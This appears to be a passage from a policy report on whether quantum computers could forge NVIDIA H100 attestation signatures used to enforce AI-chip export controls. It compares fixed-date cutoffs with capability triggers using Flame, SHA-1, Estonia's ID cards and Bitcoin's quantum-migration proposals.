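The forgers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function, instead of deriving Microsoft's private key. A certificate authority signs a certificate's hash, so its signature is also valid for any other certificate with the same hash. In 2004 researchers published MD5 collisions, which are pairs of files with the same hash. In a more powerful version, the chosen-prefix collision, an attacker starts with two different texts and calculates filler for each so that their hashes match. In 2008 Marc Stevens and six colleagues used this method to create a false certificate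 authority that web browsers would have trusted.

Microsoft responded with a fixed date. From 15 January 2009, the certificate authorities it recognised could no longer use MD5 signatures. But Microsoft's own licensing service for terminal servers kept using them. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary licence and one that could sign Windows software. Microsoft's service signed the licence certificate, and Flame's makers copied the signature to the other.

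Flame's makers apparently forged its certificate in February 2010, according to a statement by the researchers behind the earlier attack, which *Flame y MD5* reposts. Investigators discovered Flame 27 months later, in May 2012. A forger who answered the agency's weekly challenges for that long would have put about 117 false answers in the agency's log.

Stevens had published his own attack software in June 2009, and at first he assumed that Flame's makers had used it. His forensic software, which can recognise traces of a collision attack in a file, showed that they hadn't. CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, announced in June 2012 that Flame's makers had used an unknown variant whose design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, later reconstructed more of the method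 from the traces it had left. Alex Sotirov, who took part in the 2008 attack, estimated in *analyzing the md5 collision in flame* that the forgery had probably cost 10 to 100 times as much as that attack, unless its makers had a much faster algorithm.

The weakness in MD5 was public long before February 2010, and Microsoft had already acted on it, so Flame doesn't show that a capability trigger would have fired too late. The forgery worked because one service still used MD5 despite Microsoft's ban. Stevens told Communications of the ACM that he found it shocking that Microsoft was still using MD5 signatures at least a year after its own deadline. An agency could make the same mistake under either rule if it overlooked one verifier that still trusted elliptic-curve signatures.

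Forged chip signatures may go undetected for longer than Flame's 27 months. Flame's makers had to install their malware on other people's computers, where investigators could find and analyze it, and the forged certificate contained evidence of how they had made it. A forger who derives the H100's private key with a quantum computer leaves neither malware nor such evidence, so forensic software like Stevens's would find nothing.

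### What could give a hidden machine away

Edward Parker of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, thinks a secret machine is very unlikely because the engineering effort would be too large to hide. *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (2025) cites his view and lists likely warning signs, such as a sudden jump in published qubit counts or a demonstration of error-corrected logical qubits. But these signs only show progress by builders who publish. Companies have already demonstrated small numbers of error-corrected qubits, but the agency cannot use those demonstrations to judge the progress of a state laboratory that has never published.

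The US National Academies' 2019 report, *Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects*, proposes tracking the number of physical qubits at a constant error rate and, later, the number of logical qubits. Both measures also depend on builders reporting their results.

A hidden machine might show up in its builder's purchases instead. Superconducting qubits work at around a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, in refrigerators that only a few companies make. Google's design, scaled up to P-384, needs 750,000 to a million physical qubits. If each refrigerator held 10,000 qubits, far more than today's do, the builder would need 75 to 100 refrigerators. The builder would also need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from the decay of tritium in nuclear weapons programmes. An order of that size would be hard to miss on the open market, but a nuclear-armed state might make its own refrigerators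 and already have the gas.

Power and cooling are weaker signs. Such a refrigerator and its electronics might draw tens of kilowatts, so a building with a hundred of them would need a few megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres use. The building could also look like an ordinary data centre in satellite images.

These estimates also depend on the type of machine. Oratomic's design, the smallest published, needs about 10,000 atoms to break a weaker key than P-384. It holds them in place with lasers instead of cooling them in rows of refrigerators. Many university laboratories buy similar lasers and vacuum equipment, so if such a design works, the effort may be much easier to hide than Parker assumes. Bletchley also shows that a government can hide a large effort, although wartime discipline helped.

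People may be harder to hide than equipment. Quantum computing is a small field, so colleagues would notice if several dozen specialists in error correction stopped publishing and going to conferences. But researchers also do this when they join a startup or sign a confidentiality agreement.

In the best-known case of someone noticing such a silence, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked in Western journals in 1942 for responses to his work on nuclear fission and found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but they had not yet achieved a chain reaction, and they tested the first bomb more than three years after his letter. An agency that treated such a silence as its trigger might stop trusting signatures that are still good years too early, but the silence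 would be an excellent reason to begin arranging inspections.

### Google's withheld circuits

Flyorov's method works only while researchers normally publish. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits behind their estimate for Bitcoin's curve, arguing that it had become prudent to stop publishing details that might help an attacker. They still wanted defenders to know what resources an attack would need, since anyone who overestimates them may wait too long to prepare. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google discussed the disclosure with the US government beforehand and urged other teams to follow its example. If every team did so, silence would no longer help to distinguish a secret project from ordinary caution.

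The team published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits. Such a proof lets one party convince others that it has something without showing it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the US security company Trail of Bits, illustrates the idea with a public program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and gave 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

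Google's program takes a secret circuit as input, counts its qubits and gates, and simulates it on an ordinary computer with 9,024 random inputs. It stops with an error if any result is wrong. The program generates the inputs from the circuit itself, so Google's researchers couldn't choose ones on which a faulty circuit happened to work. The researchers also published a hash of the circuit, which commits them to one design.

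A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests about once in 10^39 attempts. One that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so someone could cheat by making trivial changes to the circuit until it passed. That matters little, because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors in the additions.

The proof therefore shows that Google had a circuit of the stated size that almost always adds points correctly on Bitcoin's curve. It covers only a single addition, so readers have to work out the resources needed for the whole attack themselves. Adapting a circuit to the full algorithm can make it larger. In *ECDSA.Fail*, the public competition to shrink such circuits, adapting one entry took 11 more logical qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates per addition. The proof doesn't cover P-384, the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits or the running time. It also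 doesn't show that anybody has a quantum computer, since every step of it ran on ordinary hardware.

The proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks the circuit. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits produced a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and supposedly no Toffoli gates, and Google's original software accepted it. The circuit actually had almost 6 million Toffolis, which Trail of Bits had hidden from the counter by giving them invalid operation codes. Trail of Bits had also used one qubit as both the input and the output of a gate, which erases the qubit and is impossible on a real quantum computer. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. A regime that accepted a zero-knowledge proof as its trigger would need independent experts to check the program first.

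The secret lasted 63 days, until Schrottenloher published his open circuits, according to Ivezic's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says the team had published the main trick four months before the proof, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. He adds that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and assures them that a solution exists, and he now thinks researchers "should just publish openly." One result of the announcement was the public competition. By September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, reported circuits from it that were below Google's low-gate limits, although the teams count differently, so the results are not strictly comparable.

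By his account, he found the tenfold improvement around the middle of 2025. Publication took roughly nine months, partly because he was busy with other projects, while outsiders kept planning with the old estimates. A hardware threshold's margin for unpublished designs should cover at least that much delay, even when the inventor's company intends to publish.

### A warning without details

The agency may also learn that something is wrong without learning what. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. A US official declined to name the companies. The NSA and two other government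 bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

The official did say that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published that week. Anthropic's discovery was about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum schemes, and stayed private only briefly. In *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026), the company shares it with several cryptographers in November, on 26 November *Nature* reports speculation about a breakthrough, and the company publishes within days. A group of cryptographers who reviewed the discovery found no practical attack on deployed standards.

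Nobody outside knows whether the other discovery affects elliptic curves. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers. That is speculation, but if he were right, P-384 signatures might become forgeable without a quantum computer.

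The NSA's warning doesn't meet a trigger that requires a broken P-384 key. If an official warning about public-key cryptography is enough, the export-control agency might have to reject every answer from Johor because of a discovery that has nothing to do with the chip's key. An American agency could at least ask the NSA whether the discovery affects P-384, but a treaty partner couldn't, or would have little reason to believe the answer.

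The NSA also mentioned hardware roots of trust, whose algorithms may be hard to update during a device's lifetime. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, systems that owners cannot fix immediately should be isolated and monitored. But isolation does little to help a regime whose only evidence is an answer the chip sends over a network.

### Why an owner might leave the chips alone

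Somebody with a secret quantum computer might not use it to forge chip identities. *Quantum Cryptanalysis*, an essay drawn from Hoofnagle and Garfinkel's 2022 book, argued that practical, economic and strategic considerations would limit the usefulness of quantum computers for codebreaking. One practical limit is the number of keys a machine can derive. A fast machine that takes 1.2 hours for a P-384 key could derive about 20 a day, so its owner could easily spare the time to forge one H100's identity. A machine that needs 5 to 50 days per key could derive only 7 to 73 a year, and forging each chip would take time its owner could otherwise use to read the messages of a foreign ministry or weapons laboratory.

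The risk of exposure is probably a better reason to hold back. Decrypting a recorded message leaves nothing for the sender or recipient to notice, but a forged attestation goes into the agency's log, where an inspector may later compare it with an empty rack. During the Second World War, Allied commanders sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they already knew about from decrypted messages, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. Someone who kept a quantum computer secret as carefully wouldn't risk revealing it to help smuggle a few chips.

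This would delay the harm, which favours waiting. But the same caution makes a public demonstration unlikely, because an owner who wants rivals to keep using breakable encryption will leave every challenge key unbroken. Similarly, Gidney thinks that if codebreaking quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to publish a zero-knowledge proof that you alone knew a much more efficient attack, because everyone would then know whom to threaten for the details. A company with investors to impress has different incentives, so a trigger that depends on an announcement is much more likely to detect a company's machine than a state's.

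Flame shows that the owner of a secret codebreaking capability may risk exposing it. Its makers used a cryptanalytic method that nobody else knew about in a forgery that investigators eventually analyzed. They had less to lose than the owner of a quantum computer would, because certificate authorities were already abandoning MD5 and the method would soon have been of little use.

A secret quantum computer will lose value in a similar way. As governments and companies move to post-quantum encryption, it will be able to read fewer new messages, although old recordings will still be worth decrypting. The H100's device key will stay the same, so the computer could still forge the chip's signatures. By the early 2030s its owner may have much less intelligence to lose by revealing it, so it would be unwise to count on the owner not to forge signatures. For a state that is secretly training a powerful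 AI system in breach of a treaty, hiding several thousand chips may also be worth more than anything it could learn from intercepted messages.

### Forgeries that inspectors could notice

The agency could notice that something is wrong with a chip's identity without finding the quantum computer. Suppose the H100 from Johor is now in Shenzhen, where its new owner rents it to customers who want proof that they are using a genuine chip. The chip attests to them with the same device key that the forger uses to answer the agency. Each verifier asks NVIDIA's online service whether the certificates are still valid, so if NVIDIA kept and compared records, it could see the same device in two cities within an hour. A careful smuggler would avoid this by never letting the real chip attest to anyone.

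The agency could detect invented chips by checking their keys against its own list of device keys. If a key missing from the list has an unbroken chain of certificates to NVIDIA's root, either the list is incomplete or someone other than NVIDIA has signed with a certificate authority's key.

Neither discovery proves that anyone has a quantum computer. A thief might have copied the authority's key, or a laboratory might have read the device key out of the chip's fuses. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys that investigators concluded had been stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The agency has to stop trusting the affected chip whatever the cause, but the cause matters for other chips because a quantum computer that can forge signatures threatens every chip with an elliptic-curve key. If false answers appeared for chips from several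 factories, with no sign of a common theft or physical tampering, a quantum computer would become a much more plausible explanation.

A physical inspection can still catch a smuggler who keeps the real chip silent. If 200 of a hall's 10,000 processors are missing, an inspector who checks 150 at random has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. With one such visit a year, the agency would probably discover a diversion of that size within about a year, however well the owner had hidden the quantum computer. If only five chips were missing, the chance of detection would be about 7% per visit.

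## How SHA-1, Estonian identity cards and Bitcoin were handled

Nobody has yet had to retire a signature scheme because of a quantum computer, but people have retired schemes that ordinary computers were about to break. Browser makers retired the hash function SHA-1 around a date that Microsoft had announced three years earlier. Estonia kept trusting the keys in its identity cards until researchers warned that the keys were weak. Bitcoin's developers are now arguing over both a fixed date and a demonstrated capability as triggers for retiring signatures that a quantum computer could forge.

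### SHA-1 and the 2017 deadline

For years most certificate authorities used SHA-1 to hash the certificates they signed, so a SHA-1 collision could have let an attacker forge a certificate. The makers of the Flame malware forged one with an MD5 collision.

Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 computations. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69, some 2,000 times fewer. That was still too much computation for anyone to attempt publicly. NIST nevertheless told US federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. A few weeks after the extended deadline, the survey company Netcraft found that NIST had just obtained a new SHA-1 certificate for its website.

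In November 2013 Microsoft set the deadline that moved websites off SHA-1. Certificate authorities would have to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2016, and Windows would stop accepting them for websites a year later. The other large browser makers chose similar dates. From late 2014 Google's Chrome showed a warning on sites whose SHA-1 certificates expired after the end of 2016, which gave site owners a reason to replace them early.

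Anyone could estimate the cost of attacking SHA-1, because the attack would run on ordinary processors with a market price. In 2012 Bruce Schneier published a forecast, based on figures from Intel's Jesse Walker, that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, a price he thought organised crime could afford. The forecast was too high. In October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin found a collision in SHA-1's inner function after ten days on 64 graphics processors. They had chosen the function's starting value, which SHA-1 fixes, so this wasn't a collision in SHA-1 itself, but it let them estimate that a full collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time.

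Researchers called for SHA-1 to be retired faster. Certificate authorities were then considering a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016, and its sponsors withdrew it. Mozilla, Microsoft and Google all discussed moving the browser cut-off to the middle of 2016, but none of them moved it.

Chrome stopped accepting publicly issued SHA-1 certificates in late January 2017, and Firefox began phasing them out at about the same time. On 23 February, CWI and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Mozilla extended the change to all Firefox users within a day or so. Microsoft had postponed its cut-off and did not block the certificates until 9 May, 75 days after the collision.

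Microsoft's delay probably did little harm. The two PDFs had to begin with the same data, and nobody published a chosen-prefix collision, the more powerful kind that Flame's makers used, for SHA-1 until January 2020. Certificate authorities had also mostly stopped signing SHA-1 certificates a year before the cut-off, so an attacker would have found few that would sign one. The 2017 deadline came about three years before the first public attack that could forge a certificate. Few people minded, because most website owners could replace a certificate in an afternoon.

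In December 2015 Cloudflare estimated that 37 million people had devices that couldn't check the signatures replacing SHA-1, and it joined Facebook in asking for special certificates to serve them. The industry didn't adopt that plan, but it did make narrower exceptions. In February 2016 Mozilla let the certificate authority Symantec issue a small number of new SHA-1 certificates for Worldpay, a payment company that had missed the issuing deadline and had thousands of card terminals that accepted only SHA-1. Later applicants had to publish their certificates before an authority signed them, so that cryptographers could look for signs of a collision. Companies could also let Chrome accept SHA-1 certificates from their own private authorities for about two more years.

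The card terminals are a better guide to the H100 than the websites are, because neither the terminals nor the chips can be replaced quickly. But the safeguard that made Worldpay's exception tolerable wouldn't work for a chip. A collision attack requires an authority to sign a specially prepared certificate, so reviewers can inspect the certificate first. Someone who has derived the H100's private key can forge signatures without anyone's help, so reviewers would have nothing to inspect. If the export-control agency exempted the operator in Johor from its cut-off, it would have to verify the chip some other way, and the signature would then add very little.

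The agency would also find it harder to choose the date than browser makers did. They could watch the price of a SHA-1 collision fall for years, and they still overestimated it. The agency would have no comparable price to watch, because nobody can rent even a small part of a quantum computer that could forge signatures.

### Estonia's 750,000 identity cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity card to sign contracts, log in to public services and vote online. On 30 August 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic privately told the Estonian authorities that the chips in about 750,000 cards generated weak RSA keys. The flaw became known as ROCA.

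An RSA public key is the product of two large secret primes, which software normally picks almost at random. To save time, a library by the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, chose primes of the form

p = kM + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first 126 primes in the case of a 2,048-bit key. M is about 970 bits long and p is 1,024, so k has only some 50 bits. The exponent a adds about 250 more. An attacker who guesses part of this information can compute the rest with a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. The researchers estimated that breaking one card's key would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core, or some $40,000 of rented time spread over many machines.

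The flaw was also easy to detect. Each prime leaves the same remainder as some power of 65537 when divided by M, and so does their product, so a computer can test a public key for this pattern in a fraction of a second. Estonia therefore knew exactly which cards were affected.

The government announced the problem on 5 September and closed the public directory of card keys, because an attacker needs the public key to start. It kept the cards in use while engineers prepared a repair, and the local elections in October went ahead with online voting. The researchers made the flaw public on 16 October and presented the full attack on 2 November. That day the prime minister, Jüri Ratas, announced that the state would suspend the affected certificates. He knew of no stolen identity but said the threat had become real. The suspension took effect on the night of 3 November, 65 days after the warning.

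By then, owners could repair their cards at home. They put the card in a reader, connected to a government server and had the chip generate new keys. This was possible because the flaw was confined to the RSA library, the chip could also make elliptic-curve keys, and the issuer could update the cards over the internet. By the end of March 2018 owners had renewed nearly half a million cards, most of them remotely, and the state then revoked the certificates on the cards that had not been renewed.

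Estonia's new keys used P-384, the elliptic curve that NVIDIA lists for its switch tray. A quantum computer that could forge the H100's signatures could therefore also forge those of the repaired cards.

The agency in charge of the H100 could copy Estonia's suspension but not its repair, because the H100's device key can't be replaced. The agency controls the verifier, so it could probably stop accepting elliptic-curve signatures in much less than 65 days. Estonia spent most of those days preparing replacement keys, whereas the agency would need the time to arrange inspections of the chip in Johor.

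Estonia also depended on who found the flaw. The researchers in Brno wanted owners to fix it, so they told the manufacturer, Infineon, in February 2017 and agreed to delay publication for eight months. Estonia heard about it only at the end of August, about seven months after Infineon. A smuggling network that made the same discovery would have told nobody, and the government would have gone on trusting the cards. Under a capability trigger, the agency similarly has to rely on the first people with a quantum computer that can forge signatures to disclose it.

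### Bitcoin's date and Bitcoin's canary

To spend bitcoin, its owner signs a transaction with an elliptic-curve key, and thousands of independently run computers, called nodes, check the signature. Once Bitcoin has a post-quantum signature scheme, owners will be able to protect their coins by moving them to a new address. The argument is about coins that nobody moves, often because the owner has died or lost the key. *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 34% of bitcoin had an exposed public key in March 2026, which a thief with a quantum computer could use to take the coins.

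The Bitcoin proposal BIP-361 sets a timetable that starts when the network activates it. About three years later, nodes would stop accepting payments into old-style addresses, though owners could still spend from them. Two years after that, an elliptic-curve signature would no longer be enough to spend coins.

The second step used to be harsher. The first version, which Jameson Lopp posted for review (jlopp, 2025, *BIP draft*), made the old signatures invalid and left any way of recovering the coins to later research. One reviewer suggested locking coins until a distant date instead, because developers could adjust a lock more easily than they could undo a permanent ban. Press reports in April 2026 still described the second step as a freeze. The June 2026 text lets owners spend after the deadline if they add a proof that a quantum thief couldn't produce.

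The proof shows that the owner knows a secret the thief doesn't, without revealing it. Most wallets built since 2012 derive their keys from one secret seed, many of them through one-way steps. A thief could use Shor's algorithm to find an address's private key, but not the earlier secret from which the wallet derived that key. Lopp and colleagues know of no such method for some of Bitcoin's oldest addresses, whose keys were not derived from a seed.

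A similar rescue for the H100 would require the chip to hold a secret from which its device key was derived by a one-way function. If the fuses store the private key itself, the chip is in the same position as the oldest bitcoin addresses, because a forger who computed that key would have the same secret as the chip. It is unclear from NVIDIA's public outline which of the two the chip stores. Even with a suitable secret, the chip would need firmware that could prove it holds that secret.

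Lopp and colleagues want a timetable because exchanges, wallet makers and owners take years to make changes and would put them off if the plan were open-ended. A deadline set in advance also avoids the need to detect the first attack, which they doubt anyone would notice. A thief could quietly derive many private keys and move the coins weeks or months later.

But BIP-361 doesn't yet contain a date. Its five years start at activation, and it can't be activated until Bitcoin has a post-quantum signature scheme, which is still listed as undecided. If activation came at the start of 2028, the final restriction would begin around the start of 2033. Curves fitted to the 2025 expert survey give a 15–33% chance that a CRQC exists by then.

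#### A reward that only a quantum computer can claim

"Avoiding An Unnecessary Quantum Freeze", by researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, proposes the main alternative. BitMEX Research's *Full List Of Research Articles* dates it to 15 April 2026. The proposal relies on a canary key, a public key whose private half nobody knows, much like the challenge keys of Dallaire-Demers and colleagues. According to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Could Avoid a Full Quantum Freeze Under New 'Canary' Proposal*, volunteers would pay bitcoin into the matching address as a reward. If anyone spent it, every node could verify a signature that only a quantum computer (or an equally serious new attack) could have made, and the network would freeze the vulnerable coins. Until then, their owners could keep spending them.

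BitMEX adds a safety window for thefts that happen before anyone claims the reward. An owner could still spend coins from an old address, but the recipient would have to wait up to 50,000 blocks, or about a year, before spending them again. If somebody claimed the reward during that time, the network could freeze the waiting coins too. A long window catches more thefts, but an honest recipient might be unable to use the coins for a year.

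The table compares the two plans, assuming that the network activates each today and nobody changes it afterwards.

| What happens | BIP-361 | BitMEX's canary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a CRQC | Some owners lose access to their coins for no reason | Coins stay spendable, perhaps with a delay |
| A company builds one in year 3 and claims the reward | There is no reward to claim, and old signatures still work until year 5 | The freeze starts at once |
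| A thief builds one in year 3 and ignores the reward | The thief can steal for two years | The thief can steal until somebody else claims the reward |
| A thief builds one in year 7 and ignores the reward | The restriction has been in force for two years | The thief can steal until somebody else claims the reward |

The third row is a problem for both approaches. A fixed date doesn't protect against a quantum computer that arrives before it, and the canary doesn't help if the computer's owner leaves the canary alone.

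#### Would anyone claim it?

BitMEX's researchers concede that the reward may be too small to tempt the first owner of a quantum computer, who could take other people's coins instead. Wallets believed to belong to Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, hold about 1.1 million bitcoin, which Paradigm's *PACTs* values at over $75 billion, and volunteers are unlikely to fund a reward that large.

*If the Quantum Canary Sings, It's Too Late*, an essay by a board member of Project Eleven, takes the objection further and expects the first owner of a capable quantum computer to value secrecy above any reward. Even a thief who wanted money might avoid the obvious targets. He could empty one exchange's large wallet and pass it off as an ordinary hack, because a signature made with a derived key looks like any other. Or he could secretly derive the keys to all the roughly 35,000 oldest holdings and spend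 them within about an hour once a competitor seemed close. The author has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

The essay also looks for a commercial use of quantum computers that would appear before they can break elliptic-curve cryptography, and so warn of the danger. Its author finds none that is valuable, clearly beyond ordinary computers and persuasive to sceptics. This makes it less likely that investors and customers would notice the danger in time without a canary.

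According to Yellow's *BitMEX Wants A Bounty, Not A Freeze, To Handle Bitcoin's Quantum Risk*, BitMEX replies that a regulated firm may prefer to claim the reward openly. That seems right for such firms. A listed company can't steal $75 billion of other people's bitcoin, so even a modest reward is better than nothing for its owners, and the publicity would be worth more than the reward. Competition might also help. During the review of Lopp's draft, a commenter argued that quantum-computer owners would break keys as soon as it was profitable, because none could trust the others to wait. The commenter meant taking old coins, but a reward that only the first claimant can collect creates the same pressure.

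None of this applies to an intelligence agency, so the reward might lead a company to announce its machine sooner but would do little to reveal that a state had built one earlier.

#### Waiting for a judgement instead of a signal

Some developers would rather wait without tying the decision to a reward. Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, wants optional post-quantum addresses now and considers a scheduled freeze an overreach. According to Stacked Bitcoin, he points out that the network has coordinated emergency changes within hours. Neha Narula, of MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, proposes making the harmless changes now and leaving the harmful ones until a CRQC is known to be close. By then, developers will see how many coins are still vulnerable. If almost everyone has moved, or if a CRQC never arrives, nobody will have to decide whether to freeze coins.

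Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that emergency action can't start until someone notices the emergency, even if it then takes only hours. Narula doesn't explain how the developers would know that a CRQC was close. But she is right that waiting can produce useful information even when it reveals nothing about the CRQC.

Other developers want to limit the damage instead of choosing when to stop trusting the signatures. BTC-ECHO's *Millionen Bitcoin in Gefahr* describes Hourglass V2, which would let people spend at most one bitcoin per block from the oldest type of address. Emptying all of those addresses would then take at least 32 years, whoever held the keys. CryptoPotato's *Steal Bitcoin, Lose Your Own BTC?* describes "quantum landmines", an idea from Narula's colleague Cory Fields, who calls it a thought experiment. An owner would secretly record a proof of ownership before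 quantum computers arrive. Anyone who later took the coins would have to lock up an equal amount of their own as collateral, which the real owner could claim by revealing the proof.

Some Bitcoin users reject all these plans. They believe that a valid signature should always be enough to spend a coin, and that the police and the courts should deal with thefts. They also object that freezing coins, even for a good reason, would show that the network can do it. Bitcoin has not adopted either rule. BIP-361 was still a draft in June 2026, and an editor of the proposals had explained during its review that publication doesn't imply endorsement by anyone but the authors. BitMEX published its plan as a research article, and its researchers said only that such a system ["may be worth consideration"], as HODL FM quotes them.

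#### A canary for the H100

An agency could set up a canary on P-384 much more easily than Bitcoin can, because it wouldn't need thousands of nodes to agree. If Bitcoin adopted BitMEX's plan, the agency could use Bitcoin's canary, since its 256-bit key should be broken somewhat before a 384-bit one. By the earlier estimates, that would give the agency three months to a year of notice, if someone claimed the reward promptly.

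The safety window is less useful for chips than for Bitcoin, where the network can freeze stolen coins before the thief spends them. The agency could treat each weekly answer from Johor as provisional for a year and discard the last year's answers if somebody claimed the reward. That would improve its records, but it couldn't undo a year of computing by a smuggler who had moved the H100 to Shenzhen.

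A smuggler also has less reason than a bitcoin thief to claim the reward. Someone who can fake the location of many chips would lose that ability by claiming the reward, and a state hiding a whole data centre from a treaty partner would be unlikely to give up that secret for money. The most useful claimant would again be a company with no interest in AI chips.

### Google's move to 2029

Some fixed dates change after they are set. On 25 March 2026, Google announced that it aims to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (Ivezic, 2026) contrasts this with Microsoft's target of 2033 and with NIST's draft dates of 2030 for discouraging the old algorithms and 2035 for banning them. Google based its date on progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and on lower estimates of the machine needed to factor large numbers. It didn't predict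 that a CRQC would exist in 2029.

Deeplinks' *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) attributes the earlier date to two new papers. Ivezic, writing on the day of the announcement, instead cites Google's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048. Both accounts may be right. Google published its new estimate for elliptic curves within days of the announcement, but Gidney had found the main improvement months before, so the people who chose 2029 may have known about it before outsiders did. An export-control agency without a quantum laboratory would have to follow Google's date or set its own later and with less information.

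Google also now recommends giving priority to signatures, whereas companies usually protect encryption first because of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. Ivezic agrees with the change but complains that Google offered little analysis to support it. Signing keys last a long time, are embedded deep in other systems and are hard to replace. The owner of the first, slow quantum computer would also want to use its limited time on the few keys that give the most access. NVIDIA's certificate authority keys fit that description, and so does a device key that lasts as long as the chip.

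Google can act on new evidence because it runs its own browser, phone system and data centres, and it started preparing in 2016. Google's date is also a deadline for installing replacements, which can't be installed on the H100. If the agency followed Google and moved its cut-off from the start of 2034 to the end of 2029, a chip sold at the end of 2026 could prove its identity remotely for only three of its six years, though the operator in Johor would have bought it expecting all six.

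The browser makers faced a smaller version of this problem in 2015. They had good evidence that their SHA-1 deadline was too late, but they kept it because too many people had planned around it. The collision came a few weeks after Chrome's cut-off. If it had come six months earlier, the browser makers would have had to choose between accepting signatures they knew to be unsafe and cutting off sites that had relied on their timetable.

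## The expected cost of each rule

Browser makers never had to compare the two ways of being wrong very carefully, because certificates are easy to replace, but an agency that checks AI chips must. No published study seems to have made this comparison for chips, so the small model below is an original illustration, and its results are only as reliable as its inputs.

T now means, more narrowly, the day forging capability reaches somebody who would use it on these chips. D is still the fixed date, and a is the detection lag plus the response time. L now means the number of years the chips need checking, rather than the covert lead. Each year the agency rejects sound signatures costs 1 unit, and each year it accepts forgeable signatures costs k units.

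So k compares two harms, and quantum experts can't supply it. If officials would accept nine months of unnecessary inspections in Johor to avoid one month of answers that a smuggler could fake, their k is 9.

### The best fixed date

The expected cost of a date D adds up the two kinds of error, year by year:

∫ from D to L of P(T > t) dt + k × ∫ from 0 to D of P(T ≤ t) dt.

To find the best D, suppose the agency considers moving the date one day later. If nobody can forge yet, it gains a day of good evidence. If somebody can, it loses k times as much. Postponing pays as long as the expected gain is larger, and the two are equal when P(T > D) = k × P(T ≤ D), or

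P(T ≤ D) = 1/(1 + k).

This is the newsvendor result from inventory theory. A newspaper seller who pays 90 cents for a copy and sells it for a dollar loses 90 cents on each unsold copy and misses 10 cents of profit on each copy he could have sold but didn't stock. He should order so few that he has only a 10% chance of having any left over. With k = 9, the agency should likewise stop trusting signatures when the chance that somebody can forge them reaches 10%, which means the best date will be too early nine times out of ten.

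For a worked example, take k = 9 and L = 10 years, which would cover chips sold over the next four years that each run for six. The chance of forging capability within ten years is 28% or 49%, the two averages from the expert survey by Mosca and Piani. The simplest way to spread that chance over the decade is a constant hazard, meaning the same chance every year that the capability arrives if it hasn't already. This works out at about 3.2% a year in the first case and 6.5% in the second. The best date is then

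D = 10 × ln(0.9) / ln(0.72) = 3.2 years ahead

in the 28% case, and 1.6 years ahead in the 49% case, where 0.51 replaces 0.72.

These dates have expected costs of 6.9 and 6.5 units. Rejecting every signature from today has expected costs of 8.5 and 7.3 units, so an agency that can't detect forging capability gains surprisingly little from choosing its date well. Trusting the signatures for all ten years has expected costs of 13.3 and 24.5 units.

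### How quickly a trigger has to work

A capability trigger without false alarms never rejects a sound signature. Its whole cost comes from the time between T and the day the agency stops. That time is a, or whatever remains of the chips' service life after T if that is shorter. The expected cost is therefore

k × E[min(a, L − T)],

counting zero if T falls after L. With k = 9 and a lag of six months, this comes to 1.2 units in the 28% case and 2.2 in the 49% case, far below the cost of any fixed date. With a lag of five years, it is 9.8 and 17.7.

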